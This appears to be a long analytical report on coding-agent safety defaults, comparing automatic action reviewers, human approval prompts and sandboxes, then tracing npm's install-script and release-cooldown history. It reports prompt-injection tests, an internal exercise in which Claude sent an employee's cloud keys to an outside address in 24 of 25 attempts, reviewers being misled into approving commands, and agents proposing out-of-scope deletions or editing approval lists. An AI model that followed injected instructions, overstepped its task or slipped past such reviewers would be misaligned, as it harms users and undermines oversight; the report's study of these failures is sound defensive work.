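Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even early on they approved roughly five in six. Anthropic says the automatic reviewer's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

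The testers also had little to lose. They weren't working on their own code, and they had a reason to click yes because they were paid to get through a session. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was harmless. Developers looking after a live database would presumably do better, though the study doesn't measure by how much. They would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the reviewer on these commands, and Wu and colleagues' findings on safety-critical work give little reason to think that high stakes make people read prompts. A more serious limit is that Anthropic selected "clearly dangerous" commands and did not publish them. Those should be the easiest for both people and the reviewer to catch. The study also did not report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands.

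People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more careful. The groups were too small for the difference between them to be reliable.

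Yan's participants had a far easier job than someone reading shell commands. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and the session took about 11 minutes. The model in the experiment couldn't block anything itself, unlike the reviewers in coding agents. The result points to a risk when a reviewer hands a decision back to the user, as Claude Code does after repeated blocks, because the user may well approve what the reviewer had just stopped. A third group, which set standing rules in advance, blocked the least. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

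### Real sessions and a test against Codex

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at the level of damage to a production system that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

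These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. If the safety systems flagged a larger number of trivial auto mode sessions, the auto mode percentage would fall without any gain in safety. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who tried auto mode in May may have been working on different things. The comparison agrees with the tester study, but it would not be convincing alone.

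In a third test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with Codex on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

The test measures the models more than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on Codex without its sandbox or reviewer succeeded 19.03% of the time, and Auto-review mode stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each vendor's browser extension. It tested the versions available on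 17 July 2026, and Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

### How the reviewers spread

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in the week before 30 April, and Cursor released its own Auto-review on 29 May. All three came out within about nine and a half weeks, whereas Claude Code and Cursor had taken six months to add a sandbox after Codex did.

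None of the three vendors credited a rival in its launch announcement. They describe the same problem in similar terms, so they may have reached the same answer separately, although the timing makes it likely that at least one was watching the others. Automatic review was also unusually attractive to ship because, unlike a sandbox, it doesn't depend on what each operating system supports, and it makes the product more useful as well as safer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it complete about 25% more code submissions, and OpenAI says a team of agents can't stop every few minutes for permission.

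Anthropic was the first vendor to offer an automatic reviewer, but Cursor was the first to turn one on by default, which it did for new users when it released its reviewer. Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan in May, according to its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, and in early June offered it as an option to customers who use Claude through other cloud companies. It declared auto mode generally available on 10 July and made it the default for individual and Team subscribers on 14 August, eleven weeks after Cursor.

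Larger customers followed, and by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with the health-privacy configuration. Automated runs still started in Manual mode and blocked any action that needed approval unless someone had arranged for that approval. Administrators can forbid auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

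When OpenAI last described the setting in detail, in May 2026, it listed the user as Codex's default reviewer and Auto-review as an alternative. Codex had less need to change, because its sandbox was already on by default and most routine commands never produced a prompt. GitHub's guidance on Copilot's sandbox is still written for users who approve commands, which suggests that the user remains the default reviewer for Copilot too.

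### Cursor's default, and how existing users were moved

Cursor's *Agent Security* says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, but Cursor's guide to run modes describes Auto-review, which runs most commands without asking, as the recommended default.

The second answer is the current one. Gomes and McPeak, who work at Cursor, wrote at the launch that Auto-review was the default for new users and that existing users could turn it on in the settings. The security page seems to preserve an older rule, since Cursor's documentation had nearly the same sentence in October 2025. Cursor had already dropped that rule before it launched Auto-review. In a forum thread titled *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a company representative said that the default was then to run commands in the sandbox without prompting. So the default for new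 users went from approving commands, to a sandbox without prompts, to a sandbox with a reviewer for whatever can't run inside it.

For existing users, Cursor added an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox, already ticked, to its approval prompts. Anyone who approved one command without noticing the box also changed the mode for later commands. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained on Cursor's forum, in *Run mode not respected*, that this violated users' consent. Cursor replied that the checkbox was an intentional nudge. Another user, in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, objected that they relied on a list of approved commands because they wanted tight control. Cursor told them how to remove the prompt and said it was looking at how the prompt behaved. Users who have stopped reading prompts are the most likely to miss the ticked box, so the design uses approval fatigue to move them to automatic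 review.

Anthropic asks users more openly whether they want auto mode. Users who had set another starting mode kept it, and Claude Code asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. An approval prompt for a shell command may also include a separate option that approves the command and turns on auto mode.

The quarter of sessions that began with checks bypassed would gain most from an automatic reviewer, but a new default doesn't affect people who deliberately chose that mode. It mainly affects people who had kept the old default and were still answering prompts. How much they benefit depends on how badly they were reviewing commands, so the case for the new default relies heavily on the tester study. The new default also adds a review for commands that users' very broad rules used to let through unchecked, and it gives new users less reason to start bypassing checks.

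### What reviewers miss

In the engineering article, Anthropic called its reviewer's 17% miss rate "the honest number" and conceded that auto mode would arguably be worse for someone who carefully checks each action before approving it. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite its history.

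Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, has since attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic cases for two weeks, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data.

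Automatic reviewers did much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests deliberately leave their limits unclear. For instance, a user asks the agent to delete old test files from a range of tickets without saying that only the user's own files should go, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of these out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%.

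The three percentages aren't a fair comparison of the reviewers, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84. A bigger concern for vendors is that the reviewers' decisions had little to do with scope. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger models did not solve this problem.

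The reviewers missed out-of-scope actions because they lacked the relevant rule. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limit, the miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than what most users would write. The experiment also included no attacker trying to get past the reviewer.

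Users have an advantage over an automatic reviewer here because they know whose files they meant, even if they didn't say so. A careful user could stop the deletion when the reviewer lacks the information to do so, but would have to notice the colleague's name in the command. Users can apply the same knowledge once by stating the limit at the start of a task, before the prompts begin.

Even the vendors warn against relying on a reviewer for security. Cursor's launch post, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the feature a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends that users who want strict control approve calls themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. These warnings are right, but they apply equally to approval prompts, which people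 also get wrong and attackers can also word to mislead. The vendors claim only that a reviewer that misses one dangerous command in ten is better than a person who misses most of them. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, where a single miss can do more harm than all the interruptions.

### Replacing the sandbox, or adding to it

A reviewer and a sandbox stop different things. A malicious install script in a package the project already lists will normally get past the reviewer, and only a sandbox would limit it as it ran. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, the agent had legitimate access to the colleague's files, and a sandbox that lets the agent do its job can't restrict access based on whose files the user meant.

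A check on whether an action matches the user's wishes can miss an attack when the user has been tricked into giving the instruction. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Hidden among ordinary setup steps was a request to read the employee's cloud login keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack. Auto mode, released after the exercise, has a rule against sending secrets out that might now stop the attempt, but the rule still depends on a model recognising what the command does.

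When the sandbox comes before the reviewer, as in Codex and Cursor, the reviewer makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. But it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox, such as an agent wiping files in the project folder. None of the tests described here compared a reviewer alone with a reviewer behind a sandbox, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

In Claude Code the two controls work independently, and a user can use both. By default, a new user gets only the reviewer, so a command it wrongly approves runs with the user's full access to the machine.

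## How far do user requests move a default?

Users can ask a vendor to match a safer rival. JavaScript's package managers provide an unusually full record of how vendors respond, because their maintainers argue about defaults in public. The largest, npm, comes with Node.js, the program most developers use to run JavaScript outside a browser. Until July 2026, npm ran install scripts without asking the user. Its maintainers had been warned about this since 2016 and understood the danger, but they changed the default only after worms had spread through install scripts and npm's main rivals had turned them off.

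### Who needs an install script

`npm install` downloads the packages a project lists, the packages those depend on, and so on. Until npm version 12, any of these packages could run an install script, even if the developer never used the package or knew it was there.

Some packages have a good reason to run install scripts. *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, points to libraries that compile C++ code for the user's machine, and to Puppeteer, a browser automation tool that downloads a copy of the Chromium browser. But few packages need scripts. The article cites academic research from 2022 that found install scripts in about 2.2% of npm packages. An earlier count, in a 2021 proposal to npm titled *Transition to a model where install scripts must be explicitly allowed*, found them in 12,035 of nearly two million packages, or 0.6%.

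The two figures probably differ because of how they were counted. Both also weight an abandoned package the same as a popular one, so neither shows how many projects depend on at least one script. That number matters more to a maintainer deciding whether a new default will break things.

Researchers were treating install scripts as a warning sign by then. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) analysed the records of 1.63 million packages for signs of weak security, and in one case study, checking for install scripts uncovered 11 malicious packages.

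### npm's answer in 2016

In January 2016, Sam Saccone sent npm a working demonstration of how install scripts could carry a worm. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, sets out the steps:

1. The attacker persuades one package author to install an infected package.
2. Its install script uses the author's saved npm login to publish a new package that carries the worm.
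3. The script adds that package as a dependency of everything else the author maintains, and publishes each one as a minor bug fix.
4. Other projects accept minor fixes automatically, so their developers install the worm, and any of them who publish packages spread it further.

Four days after receiving the report, npm replied that the scripts worked as intended and that it had no plans to change them. When CERT/CC published its notice in March, npm added that it had weighed security against usefulness and decided to keep the feature. It argued that anything short of disabling the feature would mean guessing what each script might do. npm said it would rely on halting all publishing once it spotted a worm, then removing the infected packages. Worried users could turn scripts off with the `ignore-scripts` setting.

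npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, a blog post from the same week, put the judgement plainly: the scripts were worth more than the risk of worms, though npm would keep reviewing the trade-off.

npm was right that nobody can reliably predict what a script will do. But that is an argument against scanning scripts, and a per-package approval list doesn't require any prediction. The `ignore-scripts` setting was a poor substitute for such a list because it was all or nothing. It blocked the few scripts a project needed along with the rest, and it also disabled the project's own.

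### Proposal 488

In November 2021, Francisco Tolmasky submitted the proposal with the 0.6% count to npm, as number 488 on its public tracker. He wanted npm to run a dependency's install script only if the user had allowed it, preferably for one exact version of the package. Attackers had just put malware into two popular packages, coa and rc, which gave him a recent example.

Tolmasky mainly had to answer a common objection, that anyone who installs a package will run its code anyway. He replied that often they don't. A team that uses npm only for web pages runs the downloaded code in the browser, where it can do far less damage than a script on a developer's computer. Some build machines install a project's packages but never run its code. A developer who mistypes a package name has no time to notice before the install script starts. And a reviewer is likely to miss a new dependency in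 a lockfile, the long, machine-written record of the exact packages a project uses, because GitHub often hides changes to those files.

npm's notes from a public call on 10 November 2021 show a cautious but not hostile reception. According to npm (2021), Myles Borins, who was already researching the question, worried that such a large change would discourage people from upgrading, as an earlier change to how npm handled dependencies had. Isaac Schlueter, who created npm, agreed that the proposal would shrink the target for attackers, but pointed out that npm would still be helping people run code that might be malicious. Bradley Farias had tried blocking scripts and found builds that broke. Several people on the call asked for data on what the scripts were used for and what would fail without them.

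npm did not adopt the proposal. It eventually collected 369 upvotes, a total that dates from May 2026. Because the votes accumulated over four and a half years, some of them may have come after the worms of 2025, so the figure overstates the support npm could see when it made its decision. It also includes only people who cared enough to find the thread. The developers whose builds would have broken had no reason to vote until something broke.

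### Bun first, then pnpm

npm's competitors install the same packages from the same public registry, so a safer default in one of them is easy to compare with npm's. Bun, a newer alternative to Node.js with its own package manager, blocked install scripts first. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts*, a page of its documentation, calls the tool "default-secure" and contrasts it with other npm clients. To limit the damage to ordinary projects, Bun came with a built-in list of several hundred well-known packages whose scripts it still ran. Deno, another alternative to Node.js, also refused to run the scripts without approval, and in mid-2024 it added an option for approving them one package at a time.

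The change that mattered most for npm came from pnpm, a popular package manager that many developers use in place of npm. When pnpm's maintainers asked users about blocking install scripts, they gave two reasons for doing so. Attackers had recently published a version of Rspack, a tool for bundling web code, with malware in its install script, and Bun already blocked such scripts. pnpm made the change in version 10, released on 7 January 2025 according to blog.stephane-robert.info, which takes the date from the registry's records.

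*pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Zoltan Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, as saying that every such incident brought "a tsunami of requests" to make scripts harder to run. The earlier requests had apparently not been enough to change the default. This time he added, "I really don't think we have a choice", because Bun would otherwise claim to be more secure than pnpm.

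Kochan also ran polls on GitHub and social media, and Gooding reports that most respondents favoured blocking. Only 127 people had voted in the GitHub poll, a tiny share of pnpm's users, so it was better evidence of what engaged users would tolerate than of what users in general wanted. Some objected, including Katja Lutz, a web developer, who complained that pnpm was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for npm and was now trying to be incompatible with it. Brandon Cheng, a pnpm contributor, expected a painful adjustment but predicted that people would be thankful within about a year.

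Kochan reported in *pnpm in 2025* that pnpm's downloads had doubled since 2024. That doesn't show that the new default attracted anyone, but the feared exodus of users with broken builds clearly didn't happen. pnpm then made the default stricter in version 11. An install now fails if any package has an unreviewed install script, whereas version 10 only printed a warning.

Yarn's maintainers told users in January 2025 that they were considering the same change. Fifteen months later, on 17 April 2026, Yarn announced that version 4.14 turned scripts off by default.

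| Package manager | Scripts from dependencies off by default |
|---|---|
| Bun | Before January 2025 |
| Deno | Before January 2025 |
| pnpm | 7 January 2025 |
| Yarn | 17 April 2026 |
| npm | 8 July 2026 |

### The worm arrives

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 npm packages, despite npm's plan to detect a worm and halt publishing. Its install script stole maintainers' login tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Saccone had described essentially this attack almost ten years earlier. A second wave in November compromised more than 700 packages, according to *PackageGate*, an article by the security company Koi.

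npm still didn't change its default, although the standard advice to companies after the attacks was to turn scripts off themselves. Koi then found that this advice had a hole in it. A package fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that told npm to run the attacker's program in place of Git, even with `ignore-scripts` on. Koi reported the flaw on 26 November 2025, and npm closed the report nine days later as intended behaviour, saying that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Koi had reported related flaws to pnpm, Bun and vlt, a new package manager from former npm engineers, and all three fixed them within three weeks.

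In February 2026, about ten weeks after closing Koi's report, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that npm's next major version would refuse packages from Git unless the user allowed them. It later said this blocked the route Koi had described, but didn't mention Koi. The timing doesn't prove that Koi's report caused the change, but GitHub had gone from calling the behaviour intended to planning to block it by default, while npm's competitors were already shipping fixes.

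In March 2026, attackers hijacked the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a package with about 83 million downloads a week. They added a dependency that Axios never used, solely to run an install script that gave them remote control of the machine. Semgrep reports that the first infection came 89 seconds after publication.

### Proposal 868

On 14 May 2026, JamieMagee (2026) opened proposal 868, *Make install scripts opt-in*, which made much the same request as Tolmasky's and repeated most of his reasons. JamieMagee added a section headed "npm is the last holdout", which listed pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno as package managers that blocked the scripts by default, and npm as the only major one that ran them.

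The list misdates Yarn's change of default. JamieMagee wrote that Yarn had blocked scripts since version 2 in 2020, but that version only made the setting available. According to Yarn's release notes, it began blocking scripts by default in version 4.14, released 27 days before JamieMagee opened the proposal. The claim that npm was the last holdout was therefore true when JamieMagee made it, but would have been false in early April.

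npm moved quickly this time. JamieMagee had working code for the first stage, which only warned users, by the day after opening the proposal. JamieMagee opened the code change that switched scripts off on 28 May, and a maintainer merged it on 3 June, five days before the same maintainer formally accepted the proposal. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12, which reached users on 8 July. The default changed 55 days after JamieMagee opened the proposal, and exactly ten and a half years after npm had told Saccone that the scripts worked as intended.

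npm's maintainers merged the code before accepting the proposal, which suggests that they had largely decided by the end of May, and perhaps earlier. The public thread may have influenced the details more than the decision.

In 2021 people had argued about whether to block scripts, but in 2026 JamieMagee mostly had to answer people who wanted the proposal to be stricter. One commenter asked why npm didn't abolish install scripts altogether. Another wanted approvals tied to the exact contents of each script, because a script can download something different each time it runs. JamieMagee conceded that problem but thought the right fix was to limit network access during installation. The same commenter then argued that a public list of approved packages would tell attackers which ones to compromise. Others replied that anyone could work out most of that list from a project's public files, and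 that compromising one of a few named packages is much harder than compromising any package in the project. A commenter called naugtur raised the most practical worry, asking how to keep people from approving everything.

### What changed between the two proposals

| | Proposal 488 (2021) | Proposal 868 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Block scripts unless the user allows them | The same |
| Recent attacks | Malware in coa and rc | Shai-Hulud, Axios and others |
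| Rivals cited as already blocking | None | pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno |
| Transition | A warning period, raised as an open question | Warnings in version 11, blocking in version 12, with code |
| Result | Not adopted | Default changed in 55 days |

JamieMagee gave two reasons why npm could now make a change it had judged too disruptive in 2021. The proposal had a phased plan, and more packages no longer needed install scripts because they supplied prebuilt binaries for each operating system. Both reasons have some force, but neither was really new. Tolmasky had already suggested a warning period and pointed out that many packages were moving to prebuilt binaries. His count also suggested that few packages would be affected.

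npm also went ahead without the evidence people had asked for in 2021. JamieMagee listed it as an unresolved question: nobody had up-to-date figures on how many of the most downloaded packages still used install scripts. If the lack of data had been the real obstacle in 2021, it should have been an obstacle in 2026 as well.

The remaining explanations are the attacks and pressure from rivals. Their effects are hard to separate because the worms struck after pnpm's change and before npm's. pnpm's case is slight evidence for the rivals' influence, because pnpm had already been through incidents followed by floods of requests, and Kochan named Bun as the reason he now had no choice. The rivals also weakened npm's case for keeping its default. Until 2025 npm could say that blocking scripts would break too much, and nobody could show otherwise. pnpm's users then lived with the change for a year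 and a half while installing the same packages from the same registry. npm had also bet in 2016 that it could contain a worm, and that bet failed publicly with Shai-Hulud.

The requests did supply the design. By 2026 npm had Tolmasky's case against install scripts, a second proposal that explained why package names are hard to trust, and years of comments on what would break. JamieMagee reused much of this work. Without it, npm might have taken longer to change or changed more clumsily.

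### How npm made the change cheaper

npm kept install scripts but made each project choose which ones to run. A project lists its decisions in `package.json`, the file that already names its dependencies. An entry can allow a package's scripts or deny them, and npm 12 treats a package with no entry as unreviewed and skips its scripts. GitHub (2026) describes the route it offered existing projects:

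1. Upgrade to npm 11.16 or later, which still runs the scripts but warns about each unreviewed one.
2. Run `npm approve-scripts` with an option that lists the packages waiting for a decision.
3. Approve the scripts the project needs, deny the rest, and save the list with the project so that colleagues get the same settings.
4. Upgrade to npm 12, which runs only the approved scripts.

The new default should barely affect a project that follows these steps. Anyone who is stuck can restore the old behaviour with an option called `dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, whose name warns of the risk. A strict setting stops the whole installation if any script is unreviewed.

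An approval covers one exact version by default, while a denial covers every version. When an approved package releases an update, npm blocks the new version's script until someone approves it. Both choices are the safer ones, but a project with several approved packages has to renew its approvals regularly. People may start approving them without looking, as they do with the prompts in coding agents.

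The design also has to stop one package from passing as another. npm lets a project install a package under a different name, and an author can put any name in a package's own metadata. An approval list that trusted either name could let malware run as an approved package. JamieMagee therefore had npm check the lockfile's record of which package it had fetched and from where. Koi had found that Bun checked only the name, so an attacker could call a malicious package `esbuild`, host it anywhere, and Bun would run its script because esbuild was on the built-in list. Bun has since fixed this.

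Even with this preparation, the new default doesn't reach everyone at once. Developers usually get npm with Node.js, and Node.js 24.20 still came with npm 11.19, according to a proposed change to WordPress, the website software. Developers who install that version get warnings, but the install scripts still run. The WordPress contributors had put their upgrade to npm 12 on hold and proposed staying on npm 11 while copying the new protections into their own settings, denying every dependency's install script. That gives a security-minded project the same protection as npm 12, but most projects will probably wait for a Node.js release that includes the new default.

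### Requests with no rival behind them

Other programming languages have had similar requests for as long or longer. *install script allowlists* (2026), a comparison of package managers across many languages, includes several that have gone nowhere:

- In 2012 a user of pip, the standard installer for Python packages, opened a request titled "pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet". pip can refuse every package that needs to run build code, with exceptions by name, but it doesn't do so by default.
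- Users of Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, asked for a sandbox for build scripts in July 2018 and for an approval list in April 2024. Neither had arrived by June 2026.
- The developers of the Zig language have labelled a proposal to confine build scripts "urgent", but had not yet built it.

Cargo has no close competitor that installs the same packages with safer defaults, so its users can't threaten to switch. pip competes with uv, a newer Python tool with finer controls over which packages may run build code, but uv leaves those controls off by default too. Blocking build code is also much more disruptive in some of these languages. In Rust, for instance, some packages run code during ordinary compilation, so blocking it would stop many programs from building.

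PHP's package manager, Composer, is an exception. It began asking users to approve each plug-in in December 2021 without pressure from a competing tool, so rivalry isn't strictly necessary. But plug-ins are a special kind of package that runs code inside Composer itself, so the change was less disruptive than blocking install scripts would be for npm.

### What this means for coding agents

npm's new default removes one of the dangers that coding agents face. When an agent updates a hijacked package with npm 12, the new version's install script doesn't run unless the project has approved that package in every version. The user's login keys are then safe from the script in Claude Code and Copilot, even with their sandboxes off. They aren't safe from the rest of the package, whose code runs as soon as the agent starts the project's tests.

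The approval list is less secure against the agent itself, because it lives in an ordinary project file, which coding agents can normally edit. An agent trying to repair a broken build could approve a script to clear the error. JamieMagee's design cannot distinguish an approval command run by a person from one run by an agent.

When users ask for stricter defaults in the agents themselves, vendors sometimes respond as npm did in 2016. Cursor told users who objected to its ticked Auto-review box how to remove it, much as npm had told worried users about `ignore-scripts`. Both vendors told people who complained how to opt out but kept the default for everyone else.

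Agent vendors also face stronger demands for looser defaults than npm did. Few npm users had any reason to want unknown scripts to run, whereas many agent customers would switch off the extra approval prompts that others request. Sandboxing by default doesn't have that problem, but a sandbox can break common commands, while blocking install scripts affected only a few packages.

Users who ask Anthropic or GitHub to turn on the sandbox by default can already point out that Codex and Cursor do so, which is half of the argument that worked on npm. They can't yet make the other half, that the company is the last holdout, because Claude Code and Copilot both leave their sandboxes off.

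## Why did release cooldowns spread within months?

npm took ten and a half years to stop running install scripts by default, but only about five months to match another of pnpm's protections, the release cooldown. pnpm introduced its cooldown in September 2025, and by the end of February 2026 Yarn, Bun, Deno, npm and the Python installers uv and pip had one too. Andrew Nesbitt, who surveyed the feature across package managers, couldn't think of a precedent for rival tools adopting something so fast.

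The package managers added release cooldowns as an option that users had to set themselves. pnpm and Yarn have since turned cooldowns on by default, but npm, the largest of the group, still had them off by default in October 2026.

### How a cooldown works

A project usually asks for a range of versions of a package, such as 1.2 up to 2.0. The package manager fetches the list of published versions from the registry, the public server that stores them, and normally installs the newest one in the range. With a cooldown, it first excludes every version younger than a set age. Suppose an attacker takes over a package and publishes version 1.2.9 at noon. A package manager with a one-day cooldown that runs at three o'clock skips 1.2.9 and installs 1.2.8. By noon the next day, somebody has usually reported the malicious version and the registry has removed it. pnpm and Bundler, the package manager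 for Ruby, also apply the cooldown to indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own packages need.

The best-known evidence comes from William Woodruff, a security engineer who argued for cooldowns in November 2025. He examined ten attacks that had spread through software packages. According to Nesbitt, attackers had less than a week to reach victims in eight of them, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the attacks.

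Later counts also support waiting before installing new releases. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, timed five hijacks from 2026 and found that every malicious version was gone within five hours, the quickest in 42 minutes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents since 2018 and concludes that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The samples overlap and include only detected attacks. The length of the wait also matters. One day would have covered all five of Jurković's cases, but the second Shai-Hulud wave in November 2025 lasted about three days.

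A cooldown does little against a patient attacker, as GitHub concedes. The backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool used across Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. If most package managers wait a day, attackers also have more reason to write malware that does nothing for its first two days, although a scanner that reads the code might still catch it.

The strongest objection to cooldowns, which Paterson makes in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, is that people who wait rely on people who don't, because somebody has to install the bad version and get hacked before anyone raises the alarm. Jurković's cases partly support this. Users of Lightning, a machine-learning library, reported its hijack. But when attackers published malicious versions of the TanStack web libraries, the security company StepSecurity reported them 26 minutes after the first one appeared.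 Companies that scan new releases have no reason to wait, so the warning doesn't have to come from a victim. How well scanners would do with no victims at all is unknown, and this matters more as more tools wait by default.

Paterson would rather have the registry hold new uploads in a queue, which would protect everyone without anyone having to change a setting. Debian, a Linux distribution, does something similar, normally holding a new upload in its "unstable" collection for two to ten days before moving it to "testing". A community-run server for Ruby packages, gem.coop, offers a version of its package list that leaves out anything published in the last 48 hours.

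### What waiting costs

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. When a package's maintainers publish a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, a seven-day cooldown leaves the user exposed for another week.

Most tools therefore have a way around the wait, and the better designs apply it automatically. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown for a package if the version already in use has a published security warning. pnpm's command for repairing known flaws adds each fixed version to the project's list of exceptions. npm only warns the user that the cooldown is blocking a fix. All three depend on someone having labelled the release as a security fix, so the cooldown still delays a fix that its authors publish before any warning.

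Permanently exempting a whole package from the cooldown is also a risk, because the project would then let in the package's next hijacked release. Cargo avoids exception lists. The user asks for one new version by its exact number, and Cargo records the choice in the project's lockfile.

At Jurković's company, a server that enforces a seven-day wait on npm and Python packages refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases of popular tools. Nearly every package a cooldown delays is harmless, but the delay guards against the few that are malicious.

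### Why the option spread so fast

Release cooldowns existed years before package managers adopted them. Renovate, a tool that proposes package updates to a project, had offered a waiting period for years, and a similar service called Depfu added one in 2019, mainly to reduce the number of proposals. The first package managers to add a cooldown were pnpm and Yarn, in September 2025. Bun followed in October, Deno in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February, according to a list that Willison (2026) compiled from Nesbitt's survey. uv could already ignore releases after a fixed date, which helps developers reproduce an old installation, and in December it added the moving window needed for security.

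Release cooldowns probably spread when they did because several large attacks came close together. Kochan introduced the setting in *pnpm 10.16*, citing recent attacks on popular packages. That same month, Shai-Hulud struck, and attackers phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Attackers had hijacked popular packages for years before that, and registries had removed those versions within hours too, but no package manager had added a cooldown.

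Woodruff published his argument for cooldowns on 21 November 2025, after pnpm, Yarn and Bun had all shipped them, so it can't explain how the spread began. Willison (2025) recommended the argument to a wide audience the same day, and it may well have encouraged the Python tools that followed within about ten weeks. Woodruff had called cooldowns free, easy and very effective, but insanitybit (2025) replied the next day, in *on dependency cooldowns*, that only "easy" was true.

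Release cooldowns spread quickly in large part because they were easy to implement. npm's registry had listed the publication time of every version for years, and the Python registry, PyPI, added upload times to its package index in 2022. A package manager that already receives those dates only needs to compare them with the current time and exclude recent versions, so pnpm, uv and pip could all add cooldowns without any change to the registries.

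The feature took longer where publication dates were missing or hard to reach. The compact index that Bundler normally reads from the Ruby registry has no publication times, so Bundler had to fetch them from a separate service. It shipped its cooldown on 3 June 2026, about nine months after pnpm. Cargo's developers had to finish the registry's part of the work first. The setting reached test versions of Cargo in August 2026 and the regular release on 12 November, fourteen months after pnpm, according to the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026).

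Nesbitt concludes that the presence of timestamps predicts adoption speed fairly well. But JavaScript and Python also had the most publicised attacks and several rival tools installing the same packages, whereas Ruby and Rust each have one dominant tool. This weakens the comparison. Timestamps also seem not to be the only factor in conda, a system for distributing scientific software. Mamba, a replacement for the conda command, added a cut-off for new releases in August 2026, while conda itself was still discussing one.

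Timestamps also can't explain why cooldowns spread when they did, because npm's had been available long before anyone used them for a cooldown. Most likely, timestamps determined which tools could add cooldowns quickly, and the attacks of September 2025 gave their developers a reason to add them then. Competition probably added some pressure afterwards. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) described npm's option as bringing it into line with the rest of the field.

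More package managers added cooldowns through the autumn. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reported in October that a near-final version of Microsoft's .NET 11 let users set a minimum age for packages, and two weeks later noted a cooldown in PHP's Composer 2.11. When Nesbitt last updated the survey, the package managers for Go and Dart were still discussing cooldowns, and there was no sign of discussion for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager. Projects in those languages can use an update tool such as Renovate to delay updates, but developers can still install a ten-minute-old release by hand.

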